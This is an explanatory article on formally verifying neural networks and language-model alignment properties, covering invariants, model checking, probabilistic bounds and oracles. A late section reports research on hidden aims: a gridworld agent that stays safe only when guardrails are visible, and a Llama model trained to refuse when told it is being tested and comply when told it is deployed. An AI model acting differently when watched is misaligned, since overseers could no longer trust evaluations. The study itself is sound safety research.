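# Formal verification of alignment properties in neural networks: invariants, bounded model checking and compositional proofs

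## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and for which inputs. Engineers developed it for programs and computer chips. Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1949, and Intel invested heavily in the approach after a bug in its Pentium chip, as Biere, Cimatti and colleagues recount in *Bounded Model Checking* (2003). Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, would like the same kind of guarantee for neural networks, because testing may miss an input that causes harm.

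### A network as a function

Once training has ended, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and numbers come out, such as a score for each thing the image might show. The work in between happens in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds further constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, describe such networks with a formula that for layer i comes to

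zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Here zᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, Wᵢ contains the weights and bᵢ contains the biases. Training sets W and b, and verification starts afterwards, with both fixed.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a very small network that has one input and computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Suppose the output must be at least 1 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. A tester might try 0, 0.5 and 1 and get 1, 2 and 3, all of which pass, but infinitely many inputs would remain untested. A proof can cover every input in the range. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3. The max operation, called ReLU, does not change positive numbers, so the output also lies between 1 and 3.

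The tests would have been enough for this small function, since its outputs at 0.5 and 0.6 are bound to be close. In a large network, nearly identical inputs can produce very different outputs. *Formal methods + AI*, an article by Galois, a company that does verification research, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a dog as an ostrich after someone adds noise too faint to see. A correct result on one picture is therefore weak evidence about pictures that look almost the same.

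Verifying any system requires a mathematical model of it, a specification and a checking procedure. A neural network's weights already provide the model, but it doesn't match the running network exactly, because computers round their arithmetic and most verification algorithms assume that they do not. When an output lies extremely close to the boundary of what the specification allows, rounding alone can change the result.

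The specification takes more thought. Albarghouthi writes it as a precondition on the inputs, a run of the network, and a postcondition on the outputs. For an image c of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, one specification reads:

{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }  r₁ ← f(x), r₂ ← f(c)  { class(r₁) = class(r₂) }

This property holds if, for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1, the network puts x in the same class as c. It does not define what a handwritten 7 looks like. Turing could prove his program correct because "factorial" has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi points out that people train networks for exactly those tasks that they cannot define, so they cannot prove full correctness and can only prove chosen properties one at a time. Biere and colleagues held much the same view of hardware, where the definitions are far better, writing that "there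 is no such thing as a 'correct system'", only a system that satisfies its specification. Alignment is even harder to verify because "behaves as people intend" is difficult to express as a formula.

### Proved, refuted, undecided

A program called a verifier checks whether the property holds. It either proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A counterexample is a concrete input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

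A refutation can be very short. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* uses the function f(x) = x and the property that every x within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 is in that range but gives 0.99, so the property is false.

An undecided result often means that the verifier ran out of time, but its method can also be too coarse. For example, if two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the network outputs their difference, the output is always 0. When x ranges from 0 to 1, a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron finds that both lie between 0 and 1, and can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. It cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though this is true, so its failure is not evidence of a violation.

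A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can prove every true property. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, because a program that always answers "undecided" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete by this definition. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes in soundness the requirement that every counterexample be genuine, while the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes it in completeness. The difference matters little, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

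Researchers have been willing to give up completeness, but not soundness, for speed and wider applicability. All the methods in the 2019 survey are sound, but only some are complete. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that complete methods had until then worked only on networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, whereas incomplete methods could handle larger networks and most commonly used nonlinear functions.

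*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) shows how often each of the three outcomes occurs in an annual competition, this time among thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of them and refuted 1,182, which leaves 209 without an accepted answer. That is a success rate of 94 percent, but entrants and other researchers propose the problems with present tools in mind, and the networks are small by current standards. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that the field has used for years have about 13,000 weights and biases each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, and even small language models have more than a billion.

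The scoring reflects how much the organisers care about soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input, which the organisers ran through a reference copy of the network. There is no such quick check for a claim that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for these tools, but for now users mostly have to trust the verifier's own code.

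That code has bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. One of the eight, SobolBox, works by sampling, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, so they are in effect the results of very thorough testing. The runner-up, which its makers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, had no wrong answers on record. To catch mistaken proofs, the benchmark *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary search is unlikely to find. A verifier that returns "proved" on one of these networks is wrong, though passing the benchmark does not prove that a verifier is sound.

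### Systems that run in steps

So far the system has been a function that runs once. A robot controller runs repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it acts in next. Verifiers describe such a system by defining its possible states, the states it can start in, and the steps it can take from one state to another.

Zhou and Tripakis use a counter as their example. Its state is a whole number s that starts at 0. Each step adds 1 to s, except that a step from 3 returns s to 0. The reachable states are therefore 0, 1, 2 and 3.

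An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. If Reach stands for the set of those states, P is an invariant when

Reach ⊆ { s : P(s) }.

"s is not 5" is an invariant of the counter. Here one can confirm it by listing four states, but most systems have far too many for that. The usual way round is an inductive invariant, a condition I that holds at the start and that every single step preserves:

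I(s) ∧ Next(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′),

where Next(s, s′) means that the system can go from s to s′ in one step. If I holds at the start and no step can break it, it holds forever, and nobody has to list the reachable states. The catch is that a true invariant may fail this check. "s is not 5" does fail: the state 4 satisfies it, and the step from 4 leads to 5. The counter never gets to 4, but the condition does not contain that information. The cure is to prove something stronger. "s lies between 0 and 3" holds at the start, survives every step, and implies that s is not 5.

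Finding the stronger condition takes most of the work. No general algorithm can reliably find one, so tools commonly search only among conditions of a form fixed in advance, as *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) explains.

Bounded model checking asks for less. It is an exhaustive search for violations among all runs of at most k steps. Biere and colleagues turn the search into a single formula, here for a property P that should hold in every state:

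Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ)).

The first part requires s₀ to be a starting state, the middle part requires each state to follow from the one before, and the last part requires P to fail in at least one state. A solver then searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds them, they describe a counterexample, which is a run that violates P. If none exist, no run of up to k steps violates P.

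A search up to step k cannot rule out an error at step k + 1. Suppose a faulty counter returns to 0 from 5 instead of 3, and the requirement is that s never exceed 3. A search with k = 3 finds no error, but a search with k = 4 finds the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. If a system has finitely many states, a search that finds no error up to a large enough bound is a full proof. For the correct counter that bound is 3, because every state can be reached within three steps. In realistic systems the bound is usually too large to be practical, and Biere and colleagues recommend the method above all for finding errors.

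### One pass, or a whole response

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, typically of some tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper on verifying language models, measure the cost of verification in these single runs, known as forward passes. To write a response, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response t₁ … tₙ to a prompt p is the product of the probabilities along the way:

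μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of states and steps. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each step adds one token.

One can verify either a single forward pass or the whole process of generating text, which is what users deal with. A single pass is a fixed function, like an image classifier, and its specification might require that small changes to the numbers encoding a prompt never change the most likely next token. Text generation combines random choice, repeated passes and rules for picking tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues note that existing network verifiers target deterministic relations between input and output, and do not handle this mixture. A proof about one pass does not by itself extend to the whole response. For example, proving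 that the first token is "Sorry" leaves the later tokens unverified.

Observing one response also reveals little about the others a model could give. Kapoor and colleagues gave four language models 100 harmful requests, always picking the most likely next token. None of the models produced a harmful response, so this test did not distinguish between them. The researchers then took the most likely alternative continuations and added up the probabilities of those that an automated judge labelled harmful. The total was 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

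The randomness also changes what can be proved. A language model normally turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, a function whose outputs are always greater than zero. If the program samples directly from those probabilities, every string up to the length limit has some chance of appearing, including the bad ones. The claim that the model never outputs a given string is then false for practically any string, and what can be proved instead is a bound on the string's probability. Another option is to restrict which tokens can be sampled. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMchecker, a tool that keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and verifies the outputs that remain possible. Its results hold only for generation under that restriction.

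### Which property, which inputs, what division of labour

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the claim that a verifier of language models has to establish as

for all w in D: R(M(w)) = 1,

where M is the model, D a set of inputs and R a test that returns 1 when the output is acceptable. Work on the subject differs mainly in how it fills in these letters, and in how it breaks up the proof.

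A verifier can only check a requirement R that someone has stated exactly. Errors can enter when R is translated from ordinary language, and proving a mistranslated requirement may not protect anyone, even if the proof is valid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, reports that automatic translations into formal notation are usually well-formed but much less often keep the original meaning.

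A specification must define the set of inputs, D, over which the property should hold. If D is all prompts of exactly ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10⁴⁷ members. Agarwal and colleagues note that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. Feasible proofs therefore use the network's internals, or a D with enough structure to reason about as a whole, such as a region around one known input. Some restrict D to a single prompt and analyze the possible responses instead.

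Turing proved his factorial program correct by proving a small statement about each instruction and then combining the statements. A network with billions of weights, placed inside a system with filters and tools, has no instructions of that kind, so anyone who wants to prove something about it must first decide how to divide it into parts.

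## Stating alignment properties as invariants on responses

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that must not reveal its customers' private data. Before anyone can verify this, the company has to choose a set C of safety-critical prompts, where the rule matters, and an oracle R, a fixed, deterministic procedure that returns 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for a violation. The company also has to decide whether "must not" means that leaks are impossible, rare, or rare for most prompts, since proving a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

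### From "never" to "rarely"

The strictest reading is an absolute prohibition. With μ(y | p) for the probability of response y to prompt p, it requires that

for every p in C and every y with μ(y | p) > 0: R(y) = 1.

For the chatbot, this means that no response it could possibly give to a prompt in C contains a customer's address.

A weaker reading limits the probability of a violation. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define that probability for a single prompt as the chance that the oracle rejects a randomly generated response. If v(p) stands for it, the requirement is

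v(p) = Σ μ(y | p) over all y with R(y) = 0, and v(p) ≤ δ for every p in C.

With δ = 0.001, the chatbot may leak in at most one response in a thousand on average, whichever prompt in C the user picks. Whether that is strict enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times could have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one leak.

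If C is too large for anyone to check every prompt, engineers can choose a probability distribution Q over prompts and tolerate a fraction β of bad ones:

Pr[ v(p) ≤ δ ] ≥ 1 − β, where p is a random prompt from Q.

With β = 0.05, at least 95 percent of the prompts that Q generates must meet the limit δ. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing specifications of this general kind, including some that cover a whole conversation. Its basic example is a simpler requirement that, over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm, a response is safe with probability at least 0.99. This probability averages over both prompts and responses, so a 1 percent violation rate could mean that every prompt fails 1 percent of the time, or that one prompt in a hundred always fails and an attacker could search for it. The average still limits how many prompts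 can fail often. If the average violation rate is at most 0.01, then at most a tenth of prompts can have v(p) of 0.1 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01.

Fairness needs another form, because nobody can tell from one response whether a model treats people equally. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare two prompts x and x′ that differ only in a protected attribute such as race or gender. They write H(Y) for the substance of a response Y: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Their condition is

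Pr(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ Pr(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h.

A man and a woman who describe the same flu symptoms should get the same advice with about the same probability, although the pronouns may differ. Verifying this requires a number in place of "about the same", for example a difference of at most 0.02 between the two probabilities.

The image specification in the previous section also compared two runs of a network, but it only required checking that two class labels were equal. This one requires computing H, which Demir and colleagues say has no general form for open-ended text. The prompts also need careful selection because some questions call for different answers. For example, advice on prostate screening should depend on sex. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each by whether the attribute affects the correct answer, so that they would require equal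 treatment only where it makes sense.

### Why sampling breaks "never"

Softmax gives every string up to the length limit some chance of appearing, so ordinary sampling breaks any absolute prohibition that such a string could violate. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the formula for the probability of a token v, where zᵤ is the network's score for token u:

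P(v | text so far) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ).

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token's probability is ever zero. If a private address is 20 tokens long and the model would pick each of those tokens with probability 0.01, the whole address appears with probability 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A machine that had written a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have written that one. The absolute prohibition is still false, because it requires the probability to be exactly zero.

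Small probabilities can also add up. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of length 20. If 10³⁸ of them revealed something private, each with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, the total chance of a leak would be 1 percent. A limit on v(p) therefore has to cover the sum over all violating responses, which makes it more useful to a developer than the probability of any one string.

Neither more training nor a lower temperature removes the problem. Training changes the scores but not the softmax formula. Temperature is a constant that divides every score before softmax, and lowering it makes unlikely tokens much less likely but not impossible. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains why softmax never reaches zero. Softmax gives the best trade-off between high scores and high entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. As a probability approaches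 zero, the rate at which raising it adds entropy grows without limit, so the best trade-off gives every token a nonzero probability. Replacing entropy with a quadratic penalty gives a function called sparsemax, which can give exact zeros. For three tokens with scores 1, 0.6 and −1, softmax gives 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075, while the standard form of sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

### Decoding rules that make some responses impossible

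Most chatbots use softmax, but the program that picks the tokens can still rule some of them out. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one response (ignoring ties). For a finite C, one can then check the absolute prohibition by generating that response for every prompt. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the discarded tokens as unreachable.

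Truncation makes it possible for the absolute prohibition to hold, but doesn't prove that it does. With k = 50, a prompt has about 10³⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, too many to check individually. Violations can also consist entirely of likely tokens, and then truncation makes them more likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and the second starts a harmful answer. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first two and raises the probability of the second from 0.3 to 0.33.

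Banning particular tokens doesn't reliably ban a word, because a model can usually build the same word out of smaller tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that softmax models give some probability even to token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. A ban therefore has to apply to the decoded text.

In all these cases the guarantee applies to the model together with its decoding program. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that an attacker who has a model's weights can remove its filters, and the same is true of a decoding rule. A limit on v(p) under ordinary sampling is therefore more informative for a model that anyone can download, though even that limit may fail when someone raises the temperature.

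*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that steers generation toward safe responses without changing the weights. The paper explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". Read that way, the phrase is a claim about a very small δ, whereas an absolute prohibition would need a probability of exactly one.

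### Violations that later text cannot undo

Once a response contains a customer's address, nothing the model adds can take it back. Nazeri and colleagues build this into their definition of a safety property. If Λ is the set of harmful texts, they require that

if y is in Λ and y is a prefix of ŷ, then ŷ is in Λ.

A property is prefix-closed if every prefix of an acceptable text is also acceptable. Nazeri and colleagues compare such properties to safety rules in robotics, where a robot that has hit an obstacle has broken the rule whatever it does next.

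An absolute prohibition that is prefix-closed can be stated as an invariant of text generation, "the text so far contains no violation". A decoding program can make this invariant inductive by blocking any token that would create a violation, since the empty text contains none and no step can then introduce one. The program always has a valid next step because it can end the response at any point. Prefix closure also means that a verifier that finds a violation in a partial response can count all its continuations as violations without generating them.

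Many rules are not prefix-closed. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2025) gives the example of the program text "1 + myString". As a finished expression, it would be a type error because it adds a number to a piece of text, but if the model goes on to write ".length", it becomes a correct sum of two numbers. Similarly, a writer can state a false claim and then rebut it. Even a privacy rule may not be prefix-closed. If the list of private addresses contains ann@example.co but not ann@example.com, and the oracle looks for whole addresses, adding an "m" removes the violation. Whether a rule is prefix-closed depends on how the oracle is defined, and a developer can choose a prefix-closed definition, for instance by counting a response as toxic if any prefix of it is toxic.

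If a rule is not prefix-closed, a decoding program has to look ahead. Nagy and colleagues' tool ChopChop checks at each step whether some continuation of the text would satisfy the constraint. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and the model has written "1+2". The tool forbids "+" as the next token, because that would fix the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another "2", because the model could still finish with "1+221". Every output the tool returns satisfies the constraint by construction. No algorithm can decide in general whether an acceptable continuation exists, even when checking a finished program is easy, so users of ChopChop supply procedures that narrow down the possible programs, sometimes only approximately.

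### The model that always refuses

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" reveals no private data, writes no insecure code and insults nobody. It satisfies the absolute prohibition on each of these, and therefore every limit on v(p). It also satisfies the equal-treatment condition, since everyone gets the same response.

Developers can deliberately produce this behaviour for some prompts. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) defines refusal-constrained decoding, in which the program outputs a fixed refusal with probability 1 whenever a separate classifier flags the prompt as harmful. The absolute prohibition therefore holds on flagged prompts. Flagging every prompt would extend the guarantee to all of them, but the program would then refuse harmless requests too.

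A specification therefore needs a usefulness property beside its prohibitions. One version takes a set B of ordinary prompts and an oracle U that returns 1 for a helpful response, and requires

Pr(U(Y) = 1 | p) ≥ 1 − γ for every p in B.

The model that always refuses scores zero and fails for any γ below 1. Some prompts, such as a question about how to open a lock, belong to both B and C, and a response to them has to pass both oracles.

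Usefulness is usually harder to define than harm, but Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes a small setting where one can state both exactly. Xue models rule-following in propositional Horn logic, where every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". The main example comes from the game Minecraft. A player has a sheep and a log. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. A model that follows the rules adds wool and a stick at the first step, string at the second and the fishing rod at the third. If sₜ is the set of items after t steps, Xue defines a run as

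- monotone if sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁, so that no item disappears;
- maximal if, whenever sₜ contains everything a rule needs, sₜ₊₁ contains what that rule gives;
- sound if every item in sₜ₊₁ was already in sₜ or comes from a rule whose conditions sₜ meets.

"Sound" here describes a run of the model, not a verifier. Xue proves that a run has all three properties exactly when it results from applying every applicable rule at every step. Soundness rules out anything extra, and the other two properties ensure that nothing is missing.

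A model that starts with a sheep and a log and does nothing still has only those two items at the end. Its run is monotone and sound but not maximal, so maximality serves as the usefulness property. The logic can also detect needless refusals. Xue mentions an instruction to tell users no if they ask about building bombs. If "refuse" is a fact in the logic, a model that answers the bomb question breaks maximality, and a model that refuses to give a soup recipe breaks soundness, because no rule called for a refusal. This precision requires a fixed list of facts and a complete set of rules, which most instructions in ordinary language do not provide.

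### Rules that conflict

Two prohibitions can also conflict. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes a way to handle such conflicts as part of a larger plan to build explicit ethical properties into an AI system from the start of its development. The paper begins from the problem that softmax leaves a behaviour some probability even when training strongly discourages it. A formal invariant would exclude the behaviour altogether, at least within the model of the system.

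In this scheme, each property has a priority, and some properties are hard rules. A short C program compares the actions open to the system. It starts at the highest priority, counts how many properties each action violates there, and moves down until the counts differ. It then chooses the action with fewer violations at that level. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. A truthful answer violates protection of life, which has priority 100, and a false answer violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore chooses the false answer, and the truthfulness rule needs no written exception. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the rules do not decide between them.

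Drechsler and Plump also write these properties in a notation for behaviour over time, in which the truthfulness rule is "never deliberate_lie". A system that follows their priorities sometimes lies, so this rule is not an invariant of the system. One could instead hope to prove that the system never chooses an action when a better-ranked one is available. Hard rules come closer to real invariants. The program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule if another action breaks none, and Drechsler and Plump want it to report the cases where every action breaks one.

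Their examples also include an obligation to provide assistance within a set time after the system detects a threat to life. A system that always refuses breaks that rule. In one scenario, saving someone requires disclosing confidential information, and the priorities rank disclosure above staying silent, even though silence would satisfy the privacy rule.

The scheme is easy to inspect and change, which is an advantage when people disagree about ethics. But the program must be given facts about each action, such as whether it is a deliberate lie or violates someone's autonomy, and most of the problem is working those out from a real conversation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision may be wrong if the system has classified manipulation as harmless. They demonstrate the scheme on small scenarios like the ones above, without a language model, so the demonstration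 doesn't establish anything about how one behaves.

### What an oracle can decide

The same gap appears in any specification of responses, because something has to turn a text into a verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues require only that this oracle be a deterministic procedure that reads the complete response and always reaches a verdict. A search for an email address qualifies, as does a trained classifier or a language model judge that runs deterministically. Nazeri and colleagues also allow human moderators, who fit the determinism requirement less well because two moderators can disagree about the same text.

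Decidability is therefore a weak requirement. It matters more how closely the verdict matches the rule people intended and whether the response contains the information needed to reach that verdict.

| Property | What an oracle can check | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | Whether the response contains an entry from a list | A fixed rule that reads the response alone |
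| No insecure code | Whether the code matches known insecure patterns | A fixed rule that reads the code; security itself is undecidable in general |
| No toxicity | Whether a classifier's score passes a threshold | A learned judge that reads the response alone |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Whether the response uses stock phrases, or whether it gives the help requested | A fixed rule for the phrases, a learned judge for the help |
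| Equal treatment | Whether responses to two matched prompts give the same advice | A learned judge that compares responses |
| Honesty | Whether the statements are true, where someone knows | The model's beliefs, which the response may not reveal |
| No hidden aims | Whether the responses comply with the rules | The model's aims, which the response may not reveal |

Even the simplest oracles check a proxy for the intended property. For example, a search for "ann@example.com" passes a response that gives the address as "ann at example dot com". Wadhwa and colleagues use a list of leaked addresses, a set of patterns for insecure code and a toxicity classifier as oracles, and they state their guarantees relative to those choices.

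### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle can flag an acceptable response or pass a bad one. Missed violations are the more serious problem for a safety guarantee. Whatever the oracle,

Pr(response is bad) ≤ Pr(oracle flags it) + Pr(response is bad and oracle passes it).

A proof that v(p) ≤ δ limits only the first term on the right. If 2 percent of a model's responses are harmful but get past the judge, a proof with δ = 0.001 is still valid, even though the model's total rate of harmful responses is at least 2 percent.

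Errors of both kinds are common. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises existing bias tests for counting responses that acknowledge a bias as biased. Wadhwa and colleagues found the opposite error in models that draft code before answering. In the cases they inspected, the draft passed the security check because it stopped just before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

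Learned judges have biases. Demir and colleagues tested a reward model, a network trained to score responses as people would, and found that it scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. An oracle that compared scores across the two prompts could therefore report unequal treatment even where the answers were identical. To avoid this, they swap the demographic words in one answer, such as "she" for "he", and score both answers under the same prompt. This removes any shift caused by the prompt, but not the judge's preferences between answers. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites research in which language-model judges were sensitive to the order of the answers and could not reliably score tasks they were unable to solve themselves.

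Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and adversarial testing use the same oracles, so if the oracles are unreliable, then so is all benchmarking. This seems right as a comparison between proving and testing. A verifier that uses a flawed classifier is no less reliable than a test that uses the same classifier, and it covers more responses.

The reply is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof. After a test, people can read the sampled responses and notice any the judge got wrong, but nobody can read the 10³⁴ responses that a proof may cover. Many of those are strange texts unlike any on which the classifier's developers measured its accuracy, so a low error rate on ordinary text may not carry over. Reporting the oracle's measured error rate along with the proven bound would help, as would having people check a sample of the responses it passed, especially the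 unusual ones.

### Honesty and hidden aims

Even a better judge could not check the properties in the last two rows of the table from the response alone. Drechsler and Plump define truthfulness as avoiding the deliberate communication of "believed falsehoods". If a model writes that a meeting is on Tuesday, the statement is honest if the model believes it and dishonest if the model believes the meeting is on Wednesday. The text is the same in both cases, so any oracle that reads only the text must return the same verdict. An oracle with access to the real date can check accuracy, but it will reject honest mistakes and pass a lie that happens to be true. A specification for these properties has to refer to something other than the response, such as a region of the network's internal values that researchers associate with lying or harm.

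Hidden aims raise the same difficulty for whole patterns of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro calls two sets of aims normatively indistinguishable under a given test when they produce exactly the same observations. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model's aims. Each determines how the model acts, given the conversation so far and a signal z that may indicate whether it is being tested, such as the wording of the system prompt. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of conversations, that the model's behaviour may depend on z, and that θ and θ′ lead to the same behaviour in the test conversations but not elsewhere. Under these assumptions, Santos-Grueiro proves that no behavioural test limited to those conversations can distinguish θ from θ′.

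In the proof, the probability of a test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the model's choices, averaged over z. Both factors are the same under θ and θ′, so every test result is equally likely under both, and no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish θ from θ′. The last assumption, that such a pair exists, already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, and adds two constructions to show that such pairs can occur.

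In one example, an agent on a simulated grid has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. During the test, visible guardrails always line the safe route. One agent always avoids lava, while another avoids it only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009 and 0.008 percent of the time, respectively, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. In a second environment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024 percent of runs and the other in 48.381 percent.

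The other construction uses a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output a label meaning "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when it announced deployment. With the exact prompts from training, the model chose the intended label every time on new questions. With reworded prompts, it chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model whose behaviour depends on signs of being tested. It is weak evidence that models develop this dependence without being trained to, because this model learned it from explicit examples and the learned behaviour was fragile.

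A verifier can partly avoid the question of a model's aims by proving that v(p) ≤ δ for every prompt p in C, including prompts that no tester tried. Such a proof rules out frequent violations on C whatever the model's aims are. A model with a hidden aim could satisfy this bound and still behave differently on prompts outside C, so the proof is most valuable when C includes the situations in which the model will run.

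Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and deployment. If I is the amount of information that z carries about which of the two is taking place, and both are equally likely beforehand, then the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

√(2I).

A model that cannot distinguish testing from deployment has I = 0 and must behave the same way in both. If I is 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information), its behavior differs by at most 0.1. Evaluators could therefore reduce this difference by making tests resemble real use, but I is hard to measure for a real model because any feature of the prompt could reveal whether it is a test.

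## Proving that no input in a region causes a violation

A language model builds every response out of single forward passes, and verifiers have had most of their success with single passes. To prove that a property holds for every input in a region X, a verifier usually looks for an exception:

Is there an x in X for which the output f(x) violates the property?

In VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, Ladner and colleagues use specifications that each describe what would count as a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

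A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property is y ≤ 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. In a larger network nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the verifier has to work it out from the weights.

### Encoding each ReLU as two cases

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, which solvers handle easily. ReLU bends at zero, but it is linear on either side of the bend, so y = ReLU(z) amounts to a choice between two linear cases:

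(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver accepts a network in this form and searches for values that satisfy a formula mixing logical choices with arithmetic. The example has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of cases. If x is positive and −x is negative, y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative and −x is positive, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The other two combinations are possible only at x = 0, where y is 0. None of the four combinations allows y > 1.5, so the solver has proved the property.

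Mixed-integer solvers, which companies also use for scheduling and logistics, need the choice as a number. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, one adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0.

Both encodings are exact, so a solver will always find the answer eventually, but it may take too long. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

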